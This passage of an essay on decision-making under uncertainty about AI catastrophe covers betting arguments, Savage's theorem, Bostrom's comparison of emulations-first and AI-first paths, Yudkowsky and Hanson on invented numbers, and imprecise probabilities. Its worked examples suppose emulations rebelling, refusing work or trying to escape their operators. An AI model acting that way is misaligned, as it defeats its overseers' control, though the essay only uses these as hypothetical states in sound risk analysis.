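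The betting argument applies even to people who never gamble because, as Ramsey pointed out, we are in a sense betting all the time. A person who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. But the argument shows only that credences should be consistent, and absurd opinions can be consistent too. It also assumes that each person has one price at which they would take either side of a bet, and a person who has no such price can refuse both sides.

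Nobody would be left after human extinction to settle bets on it or score forecasts of it. We therefore can't infer how likely someone thinks extinction is from their refusal to pay anything for a bet that it will happen. Bets on whether an emulation will obey instructions during its first month don't have this problem.

### Savage's theorem

In 1954, the statistician L. J. Savage gave a more general argument that starts from choices of every kind. He described a decision using states, outcomes and acts. A state is a way the world might be, such as one in which the emulation would rebel if given internet access. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, giving the emulation access leads to disaster in that state and to useful work in others.

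Savage then assumed that a person can compare any two acts, including imaginary ones that attach any outcome to any state, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. He also assumed that their preferences obey what he called the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrat would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republican would win. So he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. More generally, if two acts have the same outcome in a given state, that state shouldn't affect the choice between them.

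He also assumed that an outcome is equally desirable whichever state it occurs in, and that people's choice of which event to stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize. The remaining assumptions are more technical. One of them is that, for any preference and any outcome, we can divide the states finely enough, for instance by adding a long series of coin tosses, that substituting the outcome in any one division doesn't reverse the preference.

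Savage proved from these assumptions that there is exactly one probability function, together with a measure of how much the person values each outcome, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected value. He derived the probabilities from the person's preferences, so he didn't have to assume that anyone had numerical probabilities in mind.

This is a strong result, but critics can reject its premises. Someone who has no idea how an emulation would behave may be unable to rank every pair of acts, and someone who hasn't thought of all the possible states can't describe the acts properly. The assumption that each outcome has the same value in every state also fails for extinction, because winning money has no value if everyone is dead.

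Holden Karnofsky points out in *The Bayesian Mindset*, an essay about using explicit probabilities in everyday decisions, that the theorems require people to act as if they were maximising expected value, but not to write down probabilities and values. Vaden Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that there is an alternative to maximising expected value, in which people propose actions, criticise them, and choose whichever survives. This may well be a better way for a group to discuss a decision. But someone who criticises a precaution as too expensive for so remote a danger has already judged how remote the danger is, and the others may want to know what that judgement was.

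### Alexander's defence of one-off probabilities

Whether stating the probability helps is therefore a practical question. Scott Alexander argued that it does in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). His examples of one-off events include a Mars landing before 2050, Joe Biden's re-election and the destruction of humanity by AI.

He first argues that percentages are clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely", as did the forecasters who later answered Narayanan and Kapoor. "Very unlikely" could describe the chance of reaching either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, though only the second would require overturning known physics. A space agency might also act differently if the chance of success were 5% rather than 25%, and "unlikely" covers both.

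Critics reply that a percentage suggests more knowledge than the speaker has. Alexander answers that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't have to describe how much anyone knows. He would give heads a 50% probability for a fair coin, for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and for an unidentified process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. In ordinary speech, too, we accept the same answer to questions with very different amounts of evidence. "No" is a good answer to whether vaccines cause autism, which many excellent studies have tested, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which presumably none have. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask.

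This is right about a single bet, but the amount of evidence can matter when there is time to learn more. Suppose a coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and we don't know which side. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 50%. After one head, the probability that the next toss is also heads is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. For a coin we know to be fair, it would still be 50%. A developer whose estimate could move that much after one test has a good reason to run the test before deciding, but can't tell this from the original 50% alone.

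Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who have won competitions and made money on prediction markets. If they put the chance of a presidential impeachment at 17%, he says, the figure has properties that 38% would lack. Samotsvety's forecasts are well calibrated, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and the number changes sensibly in response to news. An oil trader who relied on it would do better over the long run than one who picked numbers at random. If someone still insists that it isn't a real probability, Alexander is willing to call it a "shmrobability", but asks that people treat it in exactly the same way.

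He then gives his own shmrobabilities, 66% for people landing on Mars before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100, and wants readers to treat these in the same way. But there is less reason to trust the 20% than Samotsvety's 17%, which was supported by a record on similar questions and by agreement among good forecasters. No such record supports the 20%, and estimates of the probability of extinction differ between groups by factors of ten or a hundred. The joke works as an argument against people who say that one-off events can't have probabilities, but it doesn't show that all such probabilities are equally reliable.

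Alexander grants that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars, which are more lightly held than a weather forecast. He also says that nobody is completely ignorant about the question. We know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, which supports a low probability, and that AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts, which supports a higher one. People weigh such facts and arrive at an estimate, and he thinks they should state it.

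He compares "Yoshua Bengio says 20%" (Bengio is a prominent AI researcher) with "climatologists say the world is warming". Both show that someone knowledgeable has found some arguments convincing, and anyone can read those arguments, but neither statement is itself an argument. The comparison makes the AI figure seem better supported than it is, because climatologists largely agree and have tested their models against measurements, while Bengio's figure is one of many that conflict.

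### Whether emulations should come first

Probabilities are most useful when both options are dangerous, because we can't choose between them just by pointing out that one is dangerous. One such choice is whether to develop brain emulations before highly advanced AI.

Let a be the probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) if AI comes first. Let e be the probability that the arrival of emulations causes one, and b the probability that AI causes one later, in a world that has survived the arrival of emulations. The total risk with emulations first is e + (1 − e)b, since the second danger arises only if the first didn't end in catastrophe. Emulations first is safer when

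e + (1 − e)b < a, or equivalently e < (a − b)/(1 − b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, e must be below about 0.11. At e = 0.1 the total risk is 19%, slightly better than 20%, and at e = 0.15 it is 23.5%. If emulations wouldn't make the later arrival of AI any safer, b equals a and no positive value of e is low enough.

This reasoning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares the two paths in words. Bostrom expects AI to follow emulations because mature AI would be more powerful, so the emulation path has two dangerous transitions where the AI path might have one. He gives reasons to think that b is lower than a. Emulations would be fast and numerous, so new AI systems would have less of an advantage over the minds trying to control them. The leading project might also gain much more time to think. If it were six months ahead of its rivals and its emulations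 ran at 100,000 times human speed, they could work on AI safety for 50,000 subjective years before anyone caught up.

Bostrom thinks the AI transition would probably be safer if emulations came first, but says it is very unclear whether the total risk would be lower. He thinks the emulation path is attractive only to people who are quite pessimistic about how biological humans would manage AI. The formula shows why, since the more dangerous AI is, the more risk is worth accepting to make it safer. Suppose emulations would halve the risk from AI. If a, the original AI risk, is 5%, then e, the risk from emulations, must be below 2.6%. If a is 50%, e can be as high as 33%.

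Even if it would be safer for emulations to arrive first, trying to develop them first might not be safer. Bostrom worries that the research could instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without reproducing a particular person, and so wouldn't have human motives by default. If there is an even chance of this, and neuromorphic AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, it contributes 15 percentage points to the total risk. With a at 20%, the attempt reduces the risk only if the half of cases where it succeeds contribute less than 5 points. But with b at 10%, those cases contribute at least 5 points even if emulations themselves are perfectly safe, so the attempt could not reduce the risk.

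Waiting for emulations may be dangerous too. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, summarises Kenzi Amodei's view that Bostrom may underestimate the dangers humanity faces before advanced AI arrives. If waiting added a 3% chance of some other catastrophe, the highest acceptable value of e in the first example would fall from about 11% to about 8%. AI has also advanced far more than emulation since 2014, so getting emulations first would now probably require slowing AI down as well as speeding up neuroscience.

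People on the discussion forum LessWrong debated this choice before Bostrom's book appeared. In early 2010 one contributor urged others to hedge by developing emulation, arguing that a thousand carefully chosen emulated people could restrain any who turned out to be dangerous. A researcher replied that developing emulations first did seem preferable, though further analysis might change that conclusion. He or she added that speeding up emulation wasn't necessarily the best use of money.

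In another exchange on the forum, one participant warned that copying and enhancing a mind might subtly alter what the person valued. A second agreed that emulation could go badly wrong, but said the warning gave no information about how likely this was. The first concluded that they disagreed about a probability, and saw no way to resolve the disagreement. The second replied that they didn't have to agree on the probability to agree on what to do.

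That reply was correct. Two people who accepted 0.2 and 0.1 for the other two risks could both support emulations first if one put e at 1% and the other at 8%, but they would support opposite policies if their estimates were 8% and 20%. They could have used the formula to identify which disagreements mattered, but not to estimate e. Estimating e depends on what anyone can find out about how an emulated person would behave.

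### A risk with no baseline

As the commenter who contrasted AI with asteroids pointed out, AI risk has no baseline without human action. A figure for p(doom) therefore includes a guess about how companies and governments will respond, and putting it straight into the break-even formula can give the wrong answer.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of a catastrophe is 20% if a government does nothing and 10% if it adopts a precaution, and thinks the government is 80% likely to adopt it. The forecaster's overall probability is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%, or 12%. If the precaution costs 8% as much as the catastrophe, it is worth adopting, because it lowers the risk by 10 points. But an official who is told only that the risk is 12% and that the precaution halves it will conclude that the precaution removes 6 points and isn't worth the cost. The forecast is 12% rather than 20% because the forecaster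 expected the government to probably adopt the precaution, which the official has now rejected.

The remedy is to ask for a separate probability for each available action. If the risk is p₀ without the precaution and p₁ with it, the precaution is worth taking when p₀ − p₁ exceeds C/L. The forecaster has to describe each option in enough detail, including what everyone else is likely to do if it is chosen, but doesn't need a baseline in which nobody takes precautions.

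These probabilities also have to reflect the action's effects. People who travel to hospital by ambulance die more often than people who go by taxi, but calling an ambulance doesn't make a patient more likely to die. Similarly, a forecaster might give a higher probability of disaster to futures in which governments restrict AI, because governments would probably restrict it after seeing it misbehave. A legislature would be wrong to take this as evidence against restrictions.

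This answers the objection that a probability without a baseline can't guide decisions. But it makes the forecaster's job harder, because a government needs an estimate for each option and most published figures give only one.

### Pascal's wager

As the loss L in the formula grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero. Suppose C is 1 and r is 0.1, as before, but someone counts all future generations and sets L at a trillion. The precaution is then worth taking if p is above 1 in 100 billion. Nobody has evidence about AI that could distinguish 1 in 100 billion from 1 in 10 trillion, but the decision would depend on which is right.

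Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God has this form. If heaven is infinitely valuable, any probability above zero that God exists is enough to justify every finite sacrifice that belief requires. The usual objection is that the same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. There might be a god who rewards only honest doubters, and if that also has a probability above zero, doubt has an infinite expected reward too. Similarly, for almost any precaution, we can imagine some unlikely way it could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. When the probabilities are too small for evidence to constrain, we can't tell which possibility is more likely.

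Savage's framework excludes infinite stakes because he assumed that no outcome is good or bad enough to reverse a preference at every probability, however small. His full set of assumptions also implies a limit to how much a person can value anything. But that limit may be very high, so a tiny probability of an enormous finite loss can still dominate a decision.

Defenders of precaution can also say that their probabilities aren't tiny. Neither Alexander's 20% nor 3% resembles the odds in Pascal's wager, and at those levels most people would take the danger seriously even without counting future generations. But the estimates may be too unstable for us to know whether the risk is that large or tiny. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked the public about extinction from AI, the median estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. For a population of eight billion, a precaution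 that removed a tenth of the risk would save an expected 16 million lives at the first figure and about 27 at the second. Saving 27 lives would still justify some spending, but hardly the same policy as saving 16 million.

### Yudkowsky's warning

Some of the strongest criticism of invented probabilities comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading populariser of both Bayesian reasoning and the fear that AI will kill everyone. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he describes a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start running. Physicists had published several arguments that it couldn't destroy the world. The speaker gave a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 that these arguments contained an error, and at least 1 in 1,000 that the collider would destroy the world if they did. Multiplying the two gives at least 1 in a million, an expected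 loss of more than 6,000 lives given the world population at the time.

Yudkowsky accepted that the physicists might be wrong but objected to the numbers, which he thought gave shaky reasoning "an undue air of authority". He also thought the numbers made it seem that another physics paper might lower the risk enough to proceed, when the same argument would apply to any paper. He proposed instead debating a general rule that would ban every physics experiment that nobody can prove safe with certainty. He thought people would then be more likely to think of relevant past cases and of everything else the rule would forbid.

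Yudkowsky advised that "numbers should come from numbers". He thought that people with only a gut feeling would usually do better to rely on it directly than to turn it into "one in a thousand" and calculate with that. He compared this to catching a ball, which people do well without computing a probability for each place it might land. The laws of probability still apply to the catcher, who could in principle make inconsistent bets that guarantee a loss, but Yudkowsky thought catching the ball mattered more than being consistent.

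Yudkowsky admitted that his attitudes were inconsistent. A lottery machine with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world alarmed him more than the collider did, yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. A commenter on *When Not to Use Probabilities* used these two attitudes to build a chain of choices in which Yudkowsky would prefer each option to the one before and end up back at the first. He had already said in the essay that he wouldn't adjust his beliefs merely to make them consistent, because he had no way of knowing which one was wrong.

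Another commenter asked about the chance that the collider would save the world, perhaps through a discovery that prevented a later disaster. The speaker's calculation had included only the chance of doomsday. If the two are about equally likely, they roughly cancel.

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky's rule in the same comments. He pointed out that most reasoning about social questions doesn't begin with numbers, so the rule would forbid numbers almost everywhere. He would "pick a number out of the air" and revise it on the slightest evidence that it didn't fit his other numbers. He thought the real danger was anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number. He also thought that having to choose numbers helps people find mistakes in their reasoning.

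In the emulation example, Hanson's method showed that no value of e could justify a push for emulation if that push was likely enough to produce neuromorphic AI. But Yudkowsky's doubt applies to a, b and e, because none of them came from a count or a measurement. The 11% threshold is also a guess, because it was calculated from two guesses.

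## The case for ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's doubt about invented numbers can still use probabilities. A forecaster may have good reasons to reject both one in a billion and 90% as the probability that the first fast emulation turns on its operators, but no reason to prefer 3% to 4%. Some philosophers and statisticians think this forecaster should keep every probability that the evidence allows and reason with all of them at once. This set or range of values, used in place of a single number to represent a belief, is called an imprecise probability.

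### Ellsberg's urn

A well-known argument for ranges comes from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes it with an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble, and each of four possible bets pays 1 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
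|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, each time choosing the bet whose chance of winning they know. But no single set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are a person's probabilities for the three colours, preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, and so b > r.

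The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since bets III and IV are bets I and II with the same prize added for yellow. Defenders of single probabilities therefore think these people are making a mistake, while defenders of ranges think they are responding sensibly to what they know. Someone who judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning will choose I over II, since 1/3 is more than 0, and IV over III, since 2/3 is more than 1/3.

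Experiments can't settle this, because a common preference can still be a mistake. The encyclopedia adds that some experimenters have found the pattern rarer than people usually assume. It also cites the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who offer another explanation. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet may have rigged it, and people who bring that suspicion to the experiment could make Ellsberg's choices even if they have precise probabilities.

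### Sets of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for the set of probability functions that represents a person's beliefs. We can picture it as a committee in which each member has a precise opinion that the evidence allows, and revises it in the ordinary way when new evidence arrives. The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lowest and highest that any member gives it. The lower and upper expected losses of an option are the lowest and highest that any member calculates. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 and the members' probabilities run from 0.25% to 12%, the expected loss runs from 2.5 to 120.

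The set is meant to represent an opinion that is itself imprecise, not to surround a precise one that the person can't find. Elga (2010) argues against ranges in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but quotes Levi as saying that indeterminacy may come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any definite number would be arbitrary. The statistician Peter Walley thought lack of information was the most important reason for imprecise probabilities.

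Defenders of ranges disagree here with Scott Alexander, who gives heads 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin with an unknown bias. A credal set can represent the difference, containing only 1/2 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the other. Alexander could answer that single probabilities also reflect the difference, because the one for the unknown coin would change more after a toss. The encyclopedia accepts this but points out that it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the fair coin. Someone who sees no reason for that preference won't think single probabilities leave anything out.

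Ranges can also follow from precise information. Suppose engineers know that each of two safeguards fails 10% of the time, but not whether they tend to fail together. The probability that both fail could be anything from 0 to 10%. It is 1% only if the failures are independent, so giving that figure without evidence of independence would be a guess.

Levi also thought that sets represent disagreement better than averages do. Suppose one forecaster thinks each of two safeguards has a 1/3 chance of failing, another thinks 2/3, and both think the failures are independent. They put the chance that both safeguards fail at 1/9 and 4/9 respectively. If we average their opinions, each safeguard has a 1/2 chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 5/18, or about 28%. Independent failures would give 25%, so the average implies a correlation that neither forecaster believes in. Keeping both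 opinions in a set avoids this.

Ranges are harder to grade, however. The encyclopedia reports a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule can grade imprecise probabilities with a single number, so the usual way of rewarding honest forecasts isn't available. A forecaster who always answers "between 0 and 100%" is never wrong but provides no useful information.

### Yudkowsky and Aaronson on betting odds

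Yudkowsky discussed Knightian uncertainty with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2013, after Aaronson wrote an essay suggesting that physics might make some human choices unpredictable even in probability. Yudkowsky said that estimating when advanced AI would arrive felt like Knightian uncertainty to him, because he came up with different probabilities on different occasions and knew he was leaving out some of the causes. But he thought he still had to turn this uncertainty into betting odds, or his choices would violate the axioms of expected utility. He cited Ellsberg's puzzle as an example of the inconsistency that results when people treat ambiguity differently from other uncertainty.

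Aaronson answered that the standard derivations of probability assume a rational agent will take one side or the other of any bet. He said that dropping this assumption makes probability intervals possible.

He was right about the derivations. In Savage's theorem, the corresponding assumption is that a person can compare any two acts. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argued that people sometimes shouldn't make such comparisons, because being undecided between two options is different from thinking them equally good. If a person thinks two options are equally good, adding a dollar to one makes it better, but a person who is undecided may remain undecided. A set of probability functions, called a credal set, can still represent preferences with gaps. Each consistent way of filling the gaps gives one function in the set.

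A person who gives a range of probabilities has one price for buying a bet and another for selling it, instead of a single price for both. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the first emulation obeys its operators for a year. Someone who thinks this is between 10% and 80% likely will buy the ticket for less than $10 and sell it for more than $80. At prices in between, they can decline to do either.

Another participant objected that refusing a bet is itself a choice, and that in real life doing nothing usually amounts to taking one side. The participant added that refusing an even chance to win a thousand times the stake is as foolish as betting on the wrong side. Aaronson replied that treating everything as a bet describes only a limiting case, since most people are averse to risk. This reply was weak, because expected utility theory already allows for risk aversion in how much people value each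 outcome. He could have said that someone who uses ranges would take the thousand-to-one bet, since the probability of winning is known to be 1/2.

The objection has more force when nobody can decline both sides of the bet, as when a government either requires safety tests or doesn't. But the choice shows at most whether the government is acting as if the probability is above or below the break-even point, not a single probability. Aaronson admitted that if someone forced him to bet, he would make a best guess by Bayesian methods, but he added that an equally rational person might guess differently.

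Yudkowsky's description doesn't fully fit the case for ranges, either. If his answers varied only because he couldn't read his own opinion accurately, there would still be a single probability to find. According to the encyclopedia, Katie Steele points out that this kind of imprecision can't justify Ellsberg's choices, because no single probability fits them. Wider ranges alone may also not solve the separate problem of the causes missing from Yudkowsky's picture.

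### Three rules for one precaution

The precaution in the earlier example costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe costing 1,000, so it breaks even if the probability of catastrophe without it is 1%. If we take the range from forecasters' estimates, that probability lies between 0.25% and 12%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it |
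|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 |
| 12% | 120 | 109 |

Under maximin expected utility, a rule associated with the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. For losses, this means choosing the option whose highest expected loss is lowest. The government therefore takes the precaution, because its highest expected loss is 109 with the precaution and 120 without it.

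Under Levi's rule, an option is E-admissible if it is best according to at least one probability in the set. Taking the precaution is best at 12% and declining it is best at 0.25%, so this test allows the government to do either. Levi added further conditions that depend on the decision-maker's values, which may narrow the choice.

A government using the midpoint rule acts as if the probability were 6.125%, halfway between the two ends of the range. Its expected loss is then 61.25 without the precaution and about 56.1 with it, so it takes the precaution.

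The maximin result depends only on the top of the range, 12%. A government following that rule would take any precaution of this kind that breaks even below 12%, even if the bottom of the range were lowered to one in a billion. But it would decline a precaution that might increase the risk by a tenth instead of reducing it, because the highest expected loss would then be 1 + 1.1 × 120, or 133, compared with 120 without the precaution.

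E-admissibility settles some cases, though not this one. If the precaution added only 0.1 to the loss, it would break even at a probability of 0.1%, and taking it would be better at every probability in the range. The expected loss would run from 2.5 to 120 without the precaution and from 2.35 to 108.1 with it. These ranges overlap almost completely, so we have to compare the options at each probability to see this.

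The midpoint depends on how we write the probabilities. A probability of 0.25% is 1 in 400, and 12% is about 1 in 8.3. Halfway between 400 and 8.3 is about 204, and 1 in 204 is 0.49%, at which the government should decline. Elga also finds it strange that evidence too vague to support an exact probability could support an exact price. Under the midpoint rule, someone whose range is 10% to 80% has to value a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens at exactly $45.

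Critics can also object that the ends of a range are precise numbers too, and ask why it stops at 12% rather than 12.1%. The encyclopedia's reply is that a model of belief needs only as much detail as its use requires, just as a model of the tides has to include the Moon but not Venus. That is reasonable, but defenders of single numbers can make the same argument, because a small error in either a single probability or the end of a range matters only for precautions that break even near that value.

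### Elga's two bets

In his main argument against ranges, Elga offers a person two bets on a statement H, one immediately after the other. Let H be the claim that the first emulation will obey its operators for a year.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The person knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing about H in between. If they take both bets, they gain $5 whatever happens.

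Someone with a single probability for H never has reason to refuse both bets. Bet A is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. But if the person's range is 10% to 80%, the expected value of A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and B's from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Under E-admissibility, they may refuse A and then refuse B, giving up a guaranteed $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this, and concludes that rationality requires precise probabilities. A government could make a similar mistake by rejecting two policies one at a time, each because its benefits were unclear, when the two together were certain to do good.

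Elga rejects three ways of avoiding the problem. The first is that refusing A might narrow the person's range to 60–80%, so that they would then accept B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho should make someone more confident that it will rain, though their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. The second is that the person might refuse A while planning to accept B. Elga compares them with someone who was offered only B. If both care only about money, they face the same choice, so he thinks rationality can't require only one of them to accept B. For the same reason, he rejects the idea of judging the sequence of choices as a whole.

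This last step is less convincing. A person who knows that both bets are coming can compare all the combinations beforehand and see that refusing both is worse than taking both. They can then avoid that outcome if they can stick to a plan, as people often can. Levi had instead accepted the result, and saw no obligation to use the same probability in both decisions.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga withdrew part of his argument, accepting that maximin expected utility escapes it if the person looks ahead. If they refuse A in the example, they will also refuse B, because B's lowest expected value is negative, and end up with nothing. If they accept A, they will then accept B, because doing so turns a possible loss into a certain $5. Seeing this, they accept both. Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin this way in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Jacob Chandler makes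 a similar point in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*. The errata also strengthen the case against the midpoint rule, because Sarah Moss had found a case in which someone following it makes bets that fit no precise probability.

Others defend more permissive rules. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires over a series of choices. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's objection fails if imprecise credences are vague in the way the word "tall" is. According to the encyclopedia, ranges might still describe belief correctly even if every decision rule for them failed. A correct description alone would be little help to a government that has to act, but Elga doesn't show that every such rule fails.

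### Learning with a range

New evidence can make a range useful without narrowing it. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if a system will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A range of 0.25% to 12% before the test then becomes about 2.4% to 58%. The new range is wider, but all of it lies above the 1% break-even probability, so all three rules now favour the precaution. A result ten times as likely if the system won't cause a catastrophe would instead give a range of about 0.025% to 1.3%.

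If the range initially runs from 0 to 1, however, no such result can narrow it. Each committee member's opinion moves, but for every possible final probability, some member ends up there. Anyone who claims complete ignorance about an unbuilt system therefore has to rule something out before they can learn anything from testing it.

Evidence that looks irrelevant can also make a precise probability imprecise, an effect called dilation. The philosopher Roger White gives the example of a fair coin and a statement X about which we know nothing. Someone who knows whether X is true covers the coin's markings, then labels the heads side with whichever of "X" and "not X" is true and the tails side with the other. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 1/2. If the coin lands with "X" showing, it has landed heads if and only if X is true, so the probability of heads is now the probability of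 X. If that runs from 10% to 80%, so does the probability of heads. If the coin shows "not X" instead, the range is 20% to 90%, so either result replaces a precise 1/2 with a wide range.

Each committee member has reasoned correctly, since the toss is evidence about heads unless X has a probability of exactly 1/2. But this leads to awkward decisions. Suppose a person can pay 40 cents for a bet that wins $1 on heads. Before seeing the coin, they expect to gain 10 cents. After seeing it, the lowest expected value is a loss of 30 or 20 cents, depending on what they see, so under maximin they would refuse the bet. So they should pay up to 10 cents to avoid looking. A developer who reasoned like this might sometimes pay to avoid a free safety test. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine whether a different way of updating or limits on which sets are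 reasonable would prevent this.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

So far, the person has known every possible outcome and been unsure only how likely each was. Unawareness means not having thought of some of the outcomes. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives an example from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, but mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors didn't know that mosquitoes carried the disease, so giving a range of probabilities to each danger they had considered would not have covered this one.

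Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness of this kind leaves us unable to compare many actions by their total consequences. His argument is for people who want to do good impartially, counting everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live. He thinks the expected value of an action should be an interval, because any precise value for outcomes we can barely describe would be arbitrary. If the interval for the difference between two actions includes both gains and losses, neither action is better, but they aren't equally good either, and slightly improving one may not make it better than the other.

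Even a small unforeseen effect can make it unclear whether a precaution would do more good than harm. At a probability of 3%, a version of the earlier precaution has an expected net benefit of 2. Suppose it might also raise or lower the probability of catastrophe by up to half a percentage point, in ways nobody has thought of. That is worth up to 5 in either direction, so the net benefit could be anywhere from −3 to 7. DiGiovanni would probably object that half a percentage point is arbitrary as well.

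He doesn't think unawareness should stop us from eating a sandwich, because we understand how sandwiches affect people and have a long record of eating them safely. He thinks we have neither this understanding nor such a record when we judge how an action will affect the development of superintelligent AI or the far future. He points out that warning people about advanced AI seemed clearly beneficial, but may have encouraged some of them to found companies to build it. He also cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who imagine that people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the far future might have spread Christianity by force and never thought of promoting science.

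The obvious objection is that this leaves us without guidance. One reader asked whether DiGiovanni couldn't even say that giving $100 to an animal charity does more for impartial welfare than torturing one's family and friends. He agreed that he couldn't, if all the effects count, but added that conscience and other moral views still forbid the torture. He also doesn't think more research is automatically the answer, because research can have unforeseen effects too. He accepts that people may have to choose for reasons other than the total consequences.

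Many people will take that answer as a reason to reject the argument. The underlying factual disagreement is about whether an action's effects fade. The reader thought they do, and that the effects we can foresee therefore outweigh the rest. DiGiovanni thought it not too implausible that events within our lifetimes could fix the long-term future. When the reader asked him to ignore everything after the first minute, he was very confident that listening to music for a minute is better than torturing someone for a minute. His argument is therefore much weaker when applied to whether an emulation will obey instructions in its first month than when applied to the total value of building it.

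*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post that borrows Elga's title, dismisses the unawareness argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities. This dismissal is premature even if Elga is right. Elga requires each person to have a precise probability, but allows that different precise probabilities may be equally reasonable on the same evidence. If 0.25% and 12% are both reasonable, a person who holds the first should decline the precaution and a person who holds the second should take it, and a government still can't tell from the evidence which of them to follow.

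### Revising after a discovery

When someone thinks of a new outcome, they have to lower the probabilities of the old ones to give it any probability. Karni and Vierø's rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old outcomes the same, so if the new outcome gets probability d, each old probability p becomes (1 − d)p.

Suppose a forecaster gives an emulation a 70% chance of cooperating, a 20% chance of refusing to work and a 10% chance of trying to escape. The forecaster then realises that the emulated mind might break down, and gives this a 20% chance. The other probabilities fall to 56%, 16% and 8%, still in the ratio 7 to 2 to 1. Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism, because ruling out a breakdown by ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the original figures.

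The rule doesn't determine the 20%. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) show in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that a person can work out all the new probabilities if they also know how likely each newly discovered result of an action is, provided that the results of different actions are independent. Independence may hold for unrelated technologies, but it is doubtful for two AI systems trained in similar ways, since whatever makes one misbehave may affect the other.

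The discovery may also be evidence about the old outcomes. If an emulation's mind can break down, the early stages of a breakdown might make it more likely to refuse work, which would give the forecaster reason to change the ratio of 7 to 2 to 1. Reverse Bayesianism covers only adding the new outcome, so the forecaster has to make any such change separately.

In a later model, Karni and Vierø (2016) allow people to anticipate discoveries. A person assigns a probability to finding some unknown consequence and a utility to that consequence. They can then include the unknown in a calculation of expected utility, but they have to supply both numbers themselves for something they cannot yet describe.

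## The case for choosing without probabilities

Someone who can't assign these probabilities may still be able to reject a bad policy. If one policy does better than another whether a new AI system turns out safe or unsafe, the probability of danger makes no difference to the choice between them. Some decision theorists and policy analysts want to extend this reasoning to harder cases by listing the ways events could plausibly go and looking for a policy that does acceptably in all of them.

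### Three policies and two states

Suppose a government can let a developer build a new system now, make the developer build it in stages with safety checks after each stage, or forbid it. If built, the system will be either safe or unsafe. The table gives invented net benefits, measured against not building.

| Policy | System is safe | System is unsafe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
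| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Build with staged checks | 60 | −40 | −40 | 40 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under maximin, the government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is best. Here the worst outcomes are −1,000, −40 and 0, so the government forbids the system. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is similar, but it chooses the policy whose lowest expected value across a set of probabilities is highest.

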